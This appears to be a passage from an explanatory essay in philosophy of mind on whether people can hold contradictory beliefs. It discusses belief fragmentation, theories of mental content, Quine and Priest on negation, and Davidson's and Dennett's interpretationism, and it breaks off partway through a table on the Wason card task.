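Bendaña and Mandelbaum also suggest, more tentatively, how fragments arise. When someone enters a new café, for example, they open a new fragment and put whatever they learn there into it, even just the meaning of an unfamiliar word. Being reminded of the café later makes the word easier to recall. If two conflicting fragments become active together, they merge, and the person deletes one of the conflicting beliefs or moves it to another fragment. Beliefs about oneself, such as the belief that one is a good person, may have copies in every fragment. Bendaña and Mandelbaum use this to explain why a person would sooner accept that experts had found exceptions to arithmetic than that experts had found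 that person stupid.

### Evidence from conditioning and implicit bias

A dog that learns in one room that a bell means food will salivate when the bell rings. If an experimenter then repeatedly rings the bell in a second room without giving the dog food, it stops salivating, which psychologists call *extinction*. When the dog returns to the first room, the bell makes it salivate again. People show the same effect, which can survive as many as 160 extinction trials. Sometimes the response returns just because time has passed. Bendaña and Mandelbaum propose that extinction changed a fragment tied to the second room and left the first room's fragment as it was.

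But the dog may have learned that the bell means food in the first room and not in the second. Both are true, and the dog could keep them in a single store. Bendaña and Mandelbaum come close to this explanation themselves when they treat the association as a relation between the bell, the food and the context. The return of the response after a delay is harder to explain this way. However, Norby notes that how easily we retrieve a memory depends on how recently and how often we have used it, so the older association might be easier to retrieve after a while.

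Bendaña and Mandelbaum explain the rebound of implicit bias in much the same way. An implicit bias is an association, such as one between a group and a stereotype, that affects someone's quick reactions even if they reject the stereotype. Experimenters can reduce a person's measured bias through training, but it often recovers after a brief delay. On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's view, the training changes only the copy of the association in the active fragment, and a later test reaches other copies. The training might instead make a few counterexamples briefly easy to recall, without changing any stored association. People might also relearn the stereotype from everyday life, or get different scores on two tests partly by chance. It would help to retest people both in the room where they had the training and in a new one, because we would expect a difference between the rooms only if context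 plays a part in the rebound.

A 1994 experiment by Johnson and Seifert is better evidence of conflicting beliefs. Participants read 13 messages about a warehouse fire. They read in the fifth that the room where the fire started had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders, and some read in the sixth that it had not. Ten minutes after the last message, 90% of those who had read the correction still referred to these materials when they answered questions about the fire. For example, one participant was asked why the fire had spread so quickly and said that oil fires are hard to put out. Yet over 90% also remembered the correction. They may have believed both messages. But the correction left the fire unexplained, so some may have doubted the correction, or given the best explanation they had read without believing it. The experimenters could have followed Sommer and Lombrozo and shown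 participants their own answers next to the correction.

Bendaña and Mandelbaum also discuss the finding that when people estimate the same quantity twice, the average of their guesses tends to be closer to the truth than either guess. The improvement is greater if three weeks pass between the guesses. They conclude that each guess draws on different information. This seems right, but someone with a single store of beliefs could also consult different parts of it each time. The experimenters had also asked participants not to repeat their first answers.

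In general, these results show that people do not use all their information at once, but they do not show that people keep it in separate places. Norby points out that a cue can determine what we retrieve even from a single store. For example, someone may be unable to name the capital of Oregon until they see the letters "Sal". Bendaña and Mandelbaum admit that they have no idea how to distinguish separate stores from one store with a limited search procedure, and they do not think the difference is important. Sommer and Lombrozo's accessibility hypothesis also requires only that people fail to bring certain beliefs to mind together. The Web is an extreme rival, and Bendaña and Mandelbaum suspect that the truth lies between it and fragmentation. The evidence fits better with the minimal definition in Bendaña's later dissertation, *Fragmentation and Some Applications* (2024), which treats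 fragmentation as the view that our access to information is selective.

### Whether fragments explain anything

Norby doubts that fragments correspond to anything psychologists have found. For example, memories of animals and of tools seem to depend on different brain systems. But a picture of an octopus may remind someone of what she knows about octopuses and not of what she knows about spiders. Her beliefs about these animals could conflict without her noticing, even though they belong to the same system.

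Norby thinks fragments explain nothing if they are only a device for modelling people. Suppose we say that Magellan acts on a belief when the fragment containing it is active. Saying that a fragment is active just means that he is acting on the beliefs in it, so we have said only that he acts on the belief when he acts on it. If we discover the conditions that make him act on it, we can use them to explain his behaviour without mentioning fragments.

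Saying instead that anyone who believes something acts on it in *some* circumstances would not distinguish beliefs from some other states that people also act on. In an example that Norby adapts from Stalnaker, someone tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. You know that the tooth isn't gold, but you go along with the description to keep the conversation moving.

The best reply is that a fragment groups beliefs that jointly guide what we do. If Lewis has the maps that Egan gives him, on Nassau Street he will look along the street for the sunset and say that the railway runs east–west too. On the train, he will look out of the side window. These predictions go beyond a list of the answers he has given so far, and they could turn out to be wrong. Elga and Rayo similarly require the situations in a table to be broad enough to reveal patterns. Under their rule for attributing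 beliefs, you do not believe that the man's tooth was gold, because you do not do enough of what a believer would do. For example, if the police asked you to describe him, you would tell them that the tooth was not gold.

This reply does not work for a fragment that we introduce to explain one answer to one question. *Belief Fragments and Mental Files* defends a model with both fragments and the files that we used to describe Pierre, but acknowledges that they risk being "either explanatorily lightweight or empirically refuted". Elga and Rayo's tables are more likely to explain too little, while Bendaña and Mandelbaum's stores are more likely to be refuted by evidence.

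### Using every premise and still going wrong

Stalnaker thought that people can miss what follows from their beliefs because the premises are in separate sets. Schwarz, in *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)*, a blog post from 2004, objects that this is often not the reason. A bad chess player knows the rules and can see where the pieces are. Together, the rules and the position imply that one move is better than another, but he chooses the worse one. If fragmentation were the explanation, the set of beliefs that guided his choice would have to leave out either the rules or the position, but he took both into account.

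A reader of the blog replied that a bad player fails because he cannot look far enough ahead. Schwarz agreed that knowing the rules and the position is not enough, but said that someone who explains such failures only by fragmentation cannot accept this. It is also a necessary truth, true in every possible world, that one move is better than the other in that position. Every fragment therefore already includes it, so the player could not learn it by joining fragments. Stalnaker would say that the player learns something about symbols, but Schwarz doubts that everyone who reasons knows about symbols.

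Such objections count heavily against the assumption that a person believes everything that follows from each fragment. Lewis was inclined to accept this assumption but said it would need a strenuous defence. We can give up the assumption and still divide the witness's beliefs into fragments. Egan, too, thinks philosophers underrate fragmentation if they treat it mainly as a way to avoid logical omniscience.

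*Fragmentation and Representation Processing* goes further and proposes to explain all limited access to information by how we process it, without any fragments. It uses Stalnaker's example of a machine that takes in two whole numbers. One component works out whether the first number is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. The machine then has enough information to settle whether the sum is odd or even, but it can't act on that information until we add a third component that compares the two results. The third component makes the information usable without merging two sets of beliefs.

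The same paper describes a second machine, which tries to turn one logical formula into another within a time limit. It might turn A into B, and B into C, but run out of time when turning A into C. This resembles a case that Bjerring and Tang raised against Elga and Rayo in 2023. Someone may easily see that A implies B and B implies C, yet miss that A implies C. In Elga and Rayo's model, if she can use both easy facts in one situation, her degrees of belief there must also fit the fact that A implies C, so we would wrongly expect her to see it.

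The paper applies the same criticism to Lewis. If he believed, while on Nassau Street, that the street ran east–west and that the railway was parallel to it, then the same fragment would contain everything that followed from those two beliefs, including that the railway did not run north–south. But he may never have been disposed to say that it didn't. Perhaps he had all three beliefs in one set and hadn't worked out that they conflicted.

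We could have settled this by asking Lewis, while he stood on Nassau Street, which way the railway ran. If he had said east–west, Egan's two maps would be right. If he had said north–south and still insisted that it was parallel to the street, the maps would be wrong, and we would do better to say that he had three beliefs he had not put together. We can't tell from Lewis's description which he would have said.

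However, the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the paper defines access relative to a condition and a behaviour, and Elga and Rayo's tables record the same thing. The paper does reject their assumption that the information in each row is coherent and complete. This better explains the chess player, who needs time and practice rather than another fragment. It is less clear that processing alone explains the witness, since we would still have to say why she relies on one description of the criminal in a line-up and another when she helps with a drawing. The paper also doesn't explain how any actual person processes information, or give a general rule for getting from what someone can access to what they believe.

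### How many fragments there are

Schwarz argues that if he joined two fragments whenever he did a calculation, his beliefs would have to be "almost infinitely fragmented", with nearly every mathematical belief in its own fragment. Even outside mathematics, it is hard to know when to stop dividing beliefs. Egan lists tasks, questions, places and incoming stimuli as possible ways of distinguishing fragments, and calls finding limits an urgent problem. Without limits, we could explain any behaviour by adding another fragment.

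Elga and Rayo recommend a table with enough rows to account for as much of the person's behaviour as possible, but few enough to describe it systematically. They allow that there may be no fact about which table is right, in which case we should choose the most useful one. This is a good reply, because it lets us say that the witness's beliefs about the beard are divided between two tasks without saying how many fragments she has altogether.

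Bendaña and Mandelbaum can't give this reply, because they think fragments are real parts of the mind. They suppose that a visitor to Spain opens one fragment for the country, another for Madrid Airport and another for the Sagrada Família. If fragments are real, there should be a definite number of them, or at least a reason why there isn't, but nobody yet knows how to count them.

Schwarz suggests that we should divide a person's beliefs into separate sets only if other explanations fail. If a man says that he is a vegetarian while eating a steak, we should first ask whether he meant what he said, what he means by "vegetarian", and whether he changed his mind.

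### Contradictions within a fragment

Dividing a person's beliefs into separate sets helps only when the inconsistency is between different beliefs. If Mara has a single belief that it is both raining and not raining, any set containing that belief will be inconsistent, and we will need impossible worlds to model it. Division also fits badly when someone has the conflicting beliefs in mind at once, as an author may when she believes each claim in her book and also believes that the book contains a mistake.

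Defenders of fragmentation can reply that no single belief has contradictory content. Bendaña and Mandelbaum leave the question open, but they doubt that we can make sense of acting on a contradiction. They ask how someone would wash if he believed that his bath both was and wasn't full of snakes. Their doubt is a reason for caution, and it fits the burden of proof we accepted in discussing Spinoza. But it does not show that such beliefs are impossible, since a person might have a belief that gives him no clear guidance about what to do.

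Dividing the content into separate sets doesn't help with the waterfall illusion. If one representation covers the rock's motion and another covers its position, each is consistent, but neither includes what the viewer reports, that one rock is rising and getting no higher. To describe her experience as a single state, we need a single representation that includes an impossible world.

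## Whether theories of how states get their content allow contradictions

An impossible world can model what someone believes or sees, but it does not explain why their mental states have the content they do. Several theories try to explain this in terms of causes, biological functions, successful actions or inferences. One of these theories might rule out contents that our models allow. So for each theory, we can ask whether Mara could have a single state that means it is both raining and not raining, and whether she could have one state that means it is raining and another that means it is not.

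### Information and error

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) was, according to *Information and Content*, one of the earliest systematic attempts to explain content in terms of information. A ringing doorbell carries the information that someone is at the door if, given that it is ringing, someone must be there. More exactly, a signal *r* carries the information that p, for someone who already knows *k*, if and only if

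P(p | *r* and *k*) = 1, while P(p | *k*) < 1.

In Dretske's sense, no signal carries contradictory information, because the probability of "p and not-p" is 0 whatever the signal. Two signals cannot carry conflicting information either. If the doorbell carries the information that someone is at the door, then someone is, and nothing else can carry the information that nobody is. Dretske would say that what we sometimes call false information is not information at all.

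Beliefs can be false, so their content cannot simply be the information they carry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of mistaking crumpled paper blowing down the street for a cat. The resulting state has the content *cat*, although no cat caused it. Dretske allowed for such errors by separating the period in which someone learns a concept from what happens afterwards. For example, while Mara is learning to recognise rain, other people show her rain in good conditions and correct her mistakes, until a certain brain state occurs only when it is raining. The state then carries the information that it is raining, which becomes its content. If a garden sprinkler later triggers the same state, Mara will falsely believe that it is raining.

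This allows two states to conflict. Suppose Mara learned to recognise rain by looking at the window, and dry weather by the silence of a tin roof. If a sprinkler wets the window while the roof is silent, one state may mean that it is raining and the other that it is not. But she could not have learned a simple state meaning that it was both raining and not raining, because no state could ever have carried that information.

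Jerry Fodor objected that a sprinkler outside during Mara's lessons would have triggered the state too. So perhaps the state always meant "rain or a sprinkler", in which case it is correct now and does not conflict with what she learns from the roof. Slater also argues, in *Naturalizing Semantics*, that Dretske's appeal to learning fails to make misrepresentation possible. This objection seems right, and a theory that cannot explain error cannot explain inconsistency either. Dretske later proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. Even a stuck fuel gauge has the function of indicating how much fuel is left.

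### Conditions under which a state does its job

Teleosemantics is the view that content depends on biological function. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) describes a system, the *consumer*, that responds to a representation R with behaviour B, and whose biological purpose is to achieve some end E. R represents the condition C that ensures that B will lead to E. For example, vervet monkeys look up when they hear a certain alarm call. Looking up helps them survive if an eagle is overhead, so the call means that there is an eagle. It means this even if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of the calls, because a thing can have a function that it rarely performs, as sperm have the function of fertilising eggs.

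Suppose that a call meant that an eagle both was and was not overhead. Some response to the call would have to have helped monkeys survive *because* an eagle was both there and not there, and this has never happened. We should take C to be the condition that explains why the response has worked in the past, and only something that has actually happened can explain that. A contradictory condition would ensure that B leads to E, since a contradiction implies everything, but it would also ensure the success of every response to every call, so it could not distinguish the content of one call from another.

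Conflict between two states is much easier to allow. If vervets also had an all-clear call, a monkey might hear it just as it saw an eagle. The monkey's response to each state would help under some possible condition. Since a false alarm does little harm and a missed eagle may be fatal, we should expect such conflicts to be common.

A representation would need parts to be contradictory. Millikan, who did most to develop teleosemantics, requires representations to have features that vary systematically with what they represent. In a honeybee's dance, these features indicate how far and in which direction other bees should fly, so even a dance that no bee has performed before indicates a particular place. But no dance is contradictory, because each indicates one place and bees have no sign for "not". A creature with signs for "and", "not" and rain could combine them to represent that it is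 both raining and not raining. Each sign would have acquired its function in combinations that were sometimes true, so the contradictory combination would not need a history of its own.

### Why reflection is not enough

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, the text for *Descartes through the Looking–Glass*, Alice says that one can't believe impossible things, and the White Queen replies that she used to practise believing them for half an hour a day. Millikan (1995) sides with the Queen in *White Queen psychology and other essays for Alice*. The title essay argues against *meaning rationalism*, which Chemero's review, *Ruth Garrett Millikan*, describes as the view that thinkers are simply given the knowledge of whether their thoughts have meaning, whether two thoughts have the same meaning, and whether a thought has a single meaning.

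Millikan (2021), in *How We Make Our Ideas Clear*, argues against this from the fact that our thoughts are mostly about things outside our minds. Whatever happens in Mara's head when she thinks of Dr Shah could happen even if Dr Shah didn't exist, so she can't tell whether her thought is about anyone just by examining it. Millikan describes three ways a thought can go wrong without the thinker knowing, and each can mislead the thinker about whether she is consistent.

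| Fault | Example | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| The thought is empty | "Bilious", as a word for a temperament that doctors once believed in | Two judgements seem to conflict, but neither is about a real property |
| Two thoughts have the same content | Pierre's thoughts of "Londres" and "London" | A contradiction looks like two compatible beliefs |
| One thought has two contents | Someone knows Dr Peters and has also met his identical twin, without realising that they are two people | Two true beliefs look like a contradiction |

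If content is just what a thought is about, then Pierre has contradictory beliefs and no amount of reflection will reveal it. As with Salmon, this view differs from our earlier verdict on Pierre largely over whether his ways of thinking count as part of the content. Millikan could add that ways of thinking do not settle whether two thoughts are about the same thing, since the thinker has to recognise this and can get it wrong. *Knowing What I'm Thinking Of* (Millikan 2021) treats this recognition as an ability that people have to different degrees. You might take a woman walking up the street to be your friend Alice, and also take the city mayor to be Alice. If you then hear that the mayor is in Washington, you have conflicting beliefs about where Alice is, and a good reason to ask whether you have mistaken someone's identity.

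Millikan thinks we can test our concepts by whether they lead us into contradictions, much as we can test two thermometers by putting them in the same liquid. If the readings differ, at least one thermometer is faulty. If thermometers of different kinds keep agreeing, we have evidence that temperature is real and that they measure it. Similarly, what feels like a cube usually looks like one, but logic does not guarantee this, and the waterfall illusion shows that our senses can conflict over a single object. Millikan infers that it is an empirical matter whether we can find concepts that let us judge the world without contradicting ourselves. This claim is about our concepts and does not imply that any rock both moves and stays still.

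Millikan has also suggested that people have a mechanism for detecting inconsistent judgements, which Shea describes in *Millikan's Consistency Testers and the Cultural Evolution of Concepts*. Suppose someone judges from several video calls that Hemara is tall, then meets her and judges that she is short. The mechanism registers the clash and makes the person less inclined to use those concepts in those ways. This is useful because testing every concept by acting on it would be dangerous, and when an action fails it is often hard to tell which of many beliefs was at fault. On this theory, the mechanism is also the consumer of judgements that do not lead directly to action, so it helps determine their content.

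Robert Rupert objects that this is circular, because the tester has to compare contents that are supposed to depend on its own past success. Shea answers that we can describe the tester as comparing the *forms* of judgements, reacting when it finds both "*a* is F" and "*a* is not F", whatever these mean. Such a mechanism would miss Pierre's conflict, because his two thoughts of London have different forms, and it would raise a false alarm about Dr Peters.

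Some evidence suggests that people monitor their own consistency. Asher Koriat found that people are more confident in answers they give repeatedly, and that their confidence tracks this consistency better than accuracy. But Shea knows of no direct test of whether a contradiction makes people less willing to use the concepts involved.

*Common-Sense Rationalism about Univocal Reasoning* (Struble 2013) explains that being rational involves being able to reason reliably without changing the subject halfway through. If Mara cannot tell by reflection whether she has changed the subject, her rationality depends partly on her surroundings. This counts against Millikan's view, but Millikan accepts the dependence and describes rationality as a property of the head and the world together. Her argument shows that reflection cannot guarantee consistency, but reflection can still be useful, since it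 was enough to reveal some people's mistakes about whales.

### Beliefs that could never guide a successful act

Frank Ramsey wrote about a chicken that avoids certain caterpillars. Avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so Ramsey suggested that we could call the chicken's behaviour a belief that they are poisonous. J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs in 1990. Shojaeenejad (2017) summarises the resulting theory, *success semantics*, as the view that a state is a belief that p if it tends to combine with a person's desires to cause behaviour that would fulfil those desires if p were true.

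Suppose that Mara wants to walk to work without getting wet and without carrying an umbrella unnecessarily. We suspect that she has a single belief that it is both raining and not raining. The difficulty is working out what she believes from what the belief makes her do.

| What the belief makes her do | When this gets her what she wants | Content, according to success semantics |
|---|---|---|
| Takes her umbrella | When it is raining | It is raining |
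| Leaves it at home | When it is not raining | It is not raining |
| Stands at the door and never sets off | Never | Something that could not be true |

Only the last row gives her a belief with impossible content, and it does so for the wrong reason, since a bad headache could also keep her at the door without being a belief in a contradiction. The theory also cannot distinguish one impossible belief from another. Suppose one man spends his life trying to square the circle with a ruler and compass, and another spends his trying to divide every angle into three equal parts with the same tools. Mathematicians have proved that neither can succeed. Since no circumstances would make either man's constructions work, their beliefs would have the same content, just as all contradictions did when we modelled contents as sets of possible worlds.

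If Mara acted on a contradictory belief and happened to stay dry, her success would not show that there are conditions under which the belief is true. Papineau describes a similar case of lucky success, in which a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and finds a pool on the way. The monkey gets water, but its belief about the stream has not served its function.

Two conflicting beliefs are easier to accommodate, but only if people do not use them together. Actions usually depend on several beliefs, so the truth of one belief does not guarantee success. *Success semantics* (Nanay 2012) sets out the standard reply, which treats the contents of beliefs as unknowns in a set of equations. If an action depends on beliefs B1, B2 and B3, then the content of B1 is what would make the action succeed given that B2 and B3 are true. Actions that combine B1 with other beliefs give us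 further equations. Lewis's three beliefs about Princeton could not all be true, so an action that depended on all three would have given us no useful equation. But each pair of them could be true, so we can work out what he believed from actions that depended on only one or two.

Success semantics faces the problem that someone may have only true beliefs about the cookies in her cupboard and still fail to get them because the door is locked. Whyte gave the standard reply, which is that people also believe that nothing will get in their way. Nanay objects that we often act without being sure of this, and that if we define the extra belief as whatever would guarantee success, the theory becomes trivial. He therefore applies success semantics only to the simple states that directly guide our movements, which he distinguishes from beliefs. Ramsey had also excluded beliefs that people express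 in words. With Nanay's restriction, the theory does not tell us what gives beliefs their content, so it gives us no reason to deny that people have contradictory beliefs.

Marcus's denial that anyone can believe the impossible is open to a similar reply. Richard discusses her view that to believe something is to be disposed to act as if it were so. It is hard to say how someone would act as if it were both raining and not raining, but this counts as much against her account of belief as against contradictory beliefs.

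### Inference and the meaning of "not"

Some philosophers hold that the content of a thought depends on its *inferential role*, the inferences a person is ready to make to and from it. For example, someone means *and* by a word if she uses it to join two statements she accepts, and is ready to infer each of them from the result. An obvious rule for "not" is that accepting a statement excludes accepting its negation. Someone who says that it is raining and not raining, and sees nothing that needs explaining, has broken this rule. The evidence that she accepts a contradiction is therefore also evidence that she does not mean *not* by the word.

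This applies mainly to open contradictions. The people with inconsistent beliefs about whales did not show that they misunderstood "not", and those who tried to correct their answers did what we would expect of people who understood it.

It also matters which inferences help determine a concept's meaning. Millikan criticises the view that a concept's meaning depends on its place in a network that may include all of a person's other concepts. If every inference mattered, Mara could hardly change her mind about the weather without changing what she meant by "rain". What she denied on Tuesday would then differ from what she had affirmed on Monday. She would hardly ever contradict herself, but a change in what she meant would be a poor reason to call her consistent.

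Of these theories, only an inferential-role theory could easily let a sign without parts mean a contradiction. We could introduce a sign, #, with rules that let you infer from it both that it is raining and that it is not. Logicians already use a single sign, ⊥, from which everything follows, and anyone can learn to use it in a proof without believing what it means.

### Quine's translator

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist who has to translate an unknown language using only what its speakers assent to and dissent from. He proposed tests for finding its words for "not" and "and". A word means "not" if adding it turns a short sentence that a speaker assents to into one he dissents from, and vice versa. A word means "and" if it joins short sentences into a longer one that he is prepared to assent to exactly when he is prepared to assent to each part. Now suppose the linguist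 reports that a speaker accepts "p and not-p".

1. If the speaker assents to "p and not-p", then by the test for "and" he is prepared to assent to "p" and also to "not-p".
2. If he assents to "p", then by the test for "not" he dissents from "not-p".
3. He would then both assent to "not-p" and dissent from it, which nobody does.
4. So the sentence that he accepts does not mean "p and not-p", and the linguist has translated it wrongly.

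Quine concluded that we should suspect the translator before we attribute an obvious contradiction to anyone. He limited the tests to short sentences because people get lost in long ones, so the argument allows for contradictions that are hard to spot.

Quine's argument depends on assuming that nobody assents to a sentence and dissents from it at the same time. Millikan points out that Quine builds this into his definitions, under which the observations that lead a speaker to affirm a sentence cannot also lead the speaker to deny it. Someone whose observations led her to do both would count as having no verdict, like someone who had not looked properly. So although Quine gives us a good reason to distrust a translation, he has not shown that nobody could accept a contradiction.

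Priest is a useful test case because he accepts some contradictions and gives reasons. One reason concerns the sentence "This sentence is not true". If it is true, then what it says is the case, so it is not true. If it is not true, then it is true, because that is what it says. Priest concludes that it is both true and not true. In *Philosophy of Logic* (1970), Quine argued that people who accept contradictions have changed the subject, because they don't mean negation by "not".

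But Priest still holds that "not-p" is true exactly when "p" is false, and false exactly when "p" is true. He gives up only the assumption that no statement is both true and false. Like Quine, he would not accept that it is raining and not raining, and he would presumably take it back if someone pointed out that he had said so. He can therefore say that he and Quine disagree about how negation behaves, as two physicists may disagree about how mass behaves without meaning different things by "mass". A defender of Quine could insist that the whole point of saying "not-p" is to exclude p. But this is what they disagree about, so we cannot settle it by stipulating that Priest means something else.

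Priest's reply seems good enough for attributing beliefs. A linguist who knew no English could identify Priest's word for "not" from thousands of ordinary sentences, then ask him about the contradictory one. His reasons for accepting it would show that he knew it was a contradiction. If he accepted contradictions everywhere and gave no reasons, the linguist would have no way to identify "not". Interpretationism, the view that people have whatever beliefs best explain their behaviour as roughly rational, has a similar limit.

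Long before Quine, philosophers disagreed about whether people can think contradictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on impossible worlds cites Hume's view that we cannot conceive of the impossible, and Hegel's complaint that logicians assumed out of mere prejudice that nobody can think a contradiction.

### Contradictions built from simple symbols

Fodor held that we think in an inner language, Mentalese, whose simple symbols get their meanings before the sentences built from them. Robert Cummins's chapter *Covariance II* starts from what Fodor called the crude causal theory, on which a symbol expresses the property that reliably causes it. On this theory, a symbol means *cat* because cats cause it. But other things, such as crumpled paper, also cause it, which raises the same problem about error as Dretske's sprinkler. Fodor's solution was that paper causes the symbol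 only because cats do, while cats would cause it even if paper did not.

Once the simple symbols have meanings, they can be combined into a contradictory thought that nothing contradictory has caused. Someone with symbols for *square*, *circle* and *and* can think of something that is both square and circular, although no such thing exists to cause the thought. Philosophers often explain thoughts of unicorns in the same way, using the concepts of a horse and a horn. The approach has difficulties with other thoughts. Many people, for instance, can think of Feynman without having any description that fits only him, so it is hard to say what simpler concepts their thought could consist of. But the approach suits the square circle quite well, since anyone who understands the phrase knows what its parts are.

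This also answers Spinoza, who thought that "square circle" was only a list of ideas. A sentence of Mentalese differs from a list because its parts stand in a definite structure. The theory also explains how Spinoza could refute his rivals by deriving contradictions from their views, since he had to be able to think "p and not-p" in order to reject it. But if we have no independent evidence that people think in Mentalese, we can't use the theory to prove that anyone has a contradictory thought.

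Fodor's causal theory covers only symbols like *cat* and *horse*. Nothing in the world causes the symbol for *not* the way cats cause the symbol for *cat*, so we need another account of its meaning. A natural one is its role in inference. On that account, people can form any number of contradictory sentences, but accepting them indiscriminately would cast doubt on what their symbol for *not* means. Being able to combine symbols makes it easy to *think* a contradiction, but doesn't settle how many a person could *believe*.

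### What each theory allows

| Theory | One simple state with contradictory content | One compound state with contradictory content | Two states with conflicting contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information in Dretske's strict sense | No | No | No |
| Information fixed by learning or function | No | Only with an added account of how states combine | Yes, if at least one misrepresents |
| Teleosemantics | No | Yes, for creatures with signs for "and" and "not" | Yes |
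| Success semantics, applied to all beliefs | Only an impossible content that is the same for every such belief | The same | Yes, if the person can act on each without using all the others |
| Inferential role | Yes, for a specially introduced sign | Yes, but openly accepting it without reasons casts doubt on the meaning of "not" | Yes, especially if the conflict is hidden |
| Fodor's theory | No | Yes | Yes |

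If Mara has two conflicting beliefs about the rain, any of these theories can accommodate them once it allows for error. A single contradictory belief is harder to accommodate, and in most cases we would need evidence that it has parts she also uses in other thoughts. She gives us such evidence whenever she says that Dr Shah is not in, or that it is raining and the bus is late. A vervet that hears an eagle call from one side and an all-clear from the other gives us no such evidence, so we can say at most that it has two conflicting states.

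## Deciding how much inconsistency a believer can have

Most theories of content allow Mara to have two conflicting beliefs about the rain, but they leave open how many such conflicts she could have before we should stop saying that she has beliefs at all. Interpretationism sets a limit, because it allows a person to have beliefs only if she can be interpreted as roughly rational. Someone too inconsistent to interpret that way would have no beliefs, though interpretationists disagree about how inconsistent that would be.

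### Davidson's principle of charity

In *Problems of Rationality* (2004), Davidson considers how we could work out a stranger's thoughts, wishes and language from scratch. We can't tell what he believes from what he says until we know what his words mean, and we can't tell what they mean without some idea of what he believes. Davidson thinks we have to begin by assuming that the stranger is much like us, and that most of his basic beliefs are true and fit together. We then allow for differences as evidence builds up. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Frege's test assumed a modest version of it, but Davidson thinks that without charity we could not attribute any beliefs to the stranger.

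His reason is that we identify a belief partly by its connections with other beliefs. Someone who believes that a piece of ice is melting must have many true beliefs about ice, such as that it is cold and turns into water. Suppose we say Mara believes it is about to rain. She wants to stay dry but has no tendency to take an umbrella, and she thinks it always pours when it rains but does not expect it to pour. The more of these connections are missing, the less reason we have to call her state a belief about rain.

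This argument sets no exact limit on inconsistency. Davidson says there is no definite list of basic principles of rationality, and that we can understand a lapse when enough of what surrounds it makes sense. He once walked into his neighbour's house by mistake, accepted a drink from the neighbour's wife, and decided that his own wife must have rearranged the furniture and bought more. The irrationality was in the pattern of his beliefs rather than in the single belief that he was at home, because by his own standards he should have considered another explanation much sooner.

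Davidson also thinks that nobody can opt out of these standards. When his father was accused of contradicting himself, he sometimes replied that he would contradict himself if he wanted to. But anyone who can decide to do that already has beliefs and intentions, and so, according to Davidson, already conforms to the standards most of the time.

### Believing each half but not the whole

Davidson holds that a person can believe p and also believe not-p, but he firmly rules out believing "p and not-p" while seeing that it has that form. His example is a man who believes he is bald and also believes he is not. Davidson says that nothing the man could say or do, even saying "I am and am not bald", would justify concluding that he believes he is both.

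It is still hard to see how the man could fail to put his two beliefs together. Davidson describes Carlos, who has failed his driving test twice and whose instructor has discouraged him. Carlos knows that his evidence as a whole suggests he will fail again. This thought is painful, so he dwells on his charm and on knowing the examiner until he believes he will pass. He remains aware of the evidence that he will fail, because this awareness keeps him looking for comfort. In the most extreme case, he believes both that he will pass and that he won't.

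Davidson describes Carlos as having a boundary in his mind. The principle that we should believe what all our evidence supports lies on the far side, and in the extreme case so does the belief that he will fail. Carlos's wish to avoid pain causes the boundary but gives him no reason to ignore the evidence. Unlike Bendaña and Mandelbaum's fragments, the two sides share nearly all their contents, since the belief that he will pass and the belief that he will fail both depend on what Carlos knows about driving tests. Davidson calls such boundaries conceptual aids for describing irrationality. But if we posit a boundary wherever we find an obvious conflict, it can't also explain why the conflict persists. In Carlos's case, his wish to avoid pain explains that.

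### Whether charity forbids known inconsistency

Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, reconstructs Davidson's case against beliefs that a person knows to be inconsistent. Slightly simplified, it runs as follows:

1. A person has a set of beliefs only if we can interpret her as having them.
2. We can interpret her only if we assume that she is within the bounds of rationality.
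3. Someone who has inconsistent beliefs, and is aware of them and of their inconsistency, is outside those bounds.
4. So nobody has beliefs that she knows to be inconsistent.

Johnston accepts interpretationism but rejects the third step. Davidson's general argument shows only that beliefs must be *mostly* consistent, and we expect a rational person to respond to her evidence as well as to be consistent. If we refuse ever to attribute a known inconsistency to her, we may have to say instead that she ignores good evidence, which could be less charitable.

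Johnston gives the example of a smoker who has resolved for the fourth time to quit. His record suggests that he will smoke again, but he has made up his mind not to, and what he does is partly up to him. Johnston thinks that he may reasonably believe both that he will smoke again and that he won't, and draw conclusions from each. The example is not decisive. The smoker might throw away his cigarettes and refuse to bet on his success, but so might someone who thought he had an even chance of quitting.

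O'Brien (2006), in *Gullible Yet Intelligible*, goes further and imagines a community whose moral code requires its members to believe whatever anyone tells them. They end up with contradictory beliefs on many subjects, yet we can understand them because we know their situation and their code. O'Brien concludes that interpretation does not require logical consistency. The example does show that we can sometimes make sense of a great deal of inconsistency if we know where it came from. But to explain their beliefs this way, we have to suppose that these people mostly keep track of who told them what and understand what their code requires. If their beliefs about those things were equally contradictory, we could no longer explain the rest.

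In *Is Having Contradictory Beliefs Possible?*, Tarnowski (2020) criticises a range of arguments for the principle that one cannot have contradictory beliefs, or cannot be described as having them. For an interpretationist, these two versions of the principle are nearly the same. Anyone else can accept that a very inconsistent mind would be hard to describe and still hold that one could exist.

### Dennett's starting point and Stich's objection

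Dennett used the term "intentional system" in *Intentional Systems* (1971) for anything whose behaviour we can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. In *True Believers* (1981), he explains how to make such predictions by adopting what he calls the *intentional stance*. We treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to want and, given its situation, what it ought to believe, and predict that it will do what would best achieve its goals if its beliefs were true. Anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way, across many situations, is a believer.

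We begin by assuming that the agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs and has no contradictory pairs of beliefs, then weaken this assumption as circumstances require. Dennett tells of a man who phoned a biologist from a bar to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds, and swore when he heard that they aren't. Dennett thinks we would need some explanation to be persuaded that the man really believed rabbits are birds. Presumably we would need more if he had also believed that rabbits have fur and that no bird does.

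Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, objects to Dennett's earlier, stricter view that we can't coherently describe an irrational person in terms of beliefs and desires. Stich's evidence includes an experiment by Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird. Each of four cards has a left and a right half, and a mask covers one half. Participants have to say which masks they must remove to find out whether every card with a circle on the left also has one on the right.

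| Card | Visible half | Could the hidden half show that the rule is false? |
|---|---|---|
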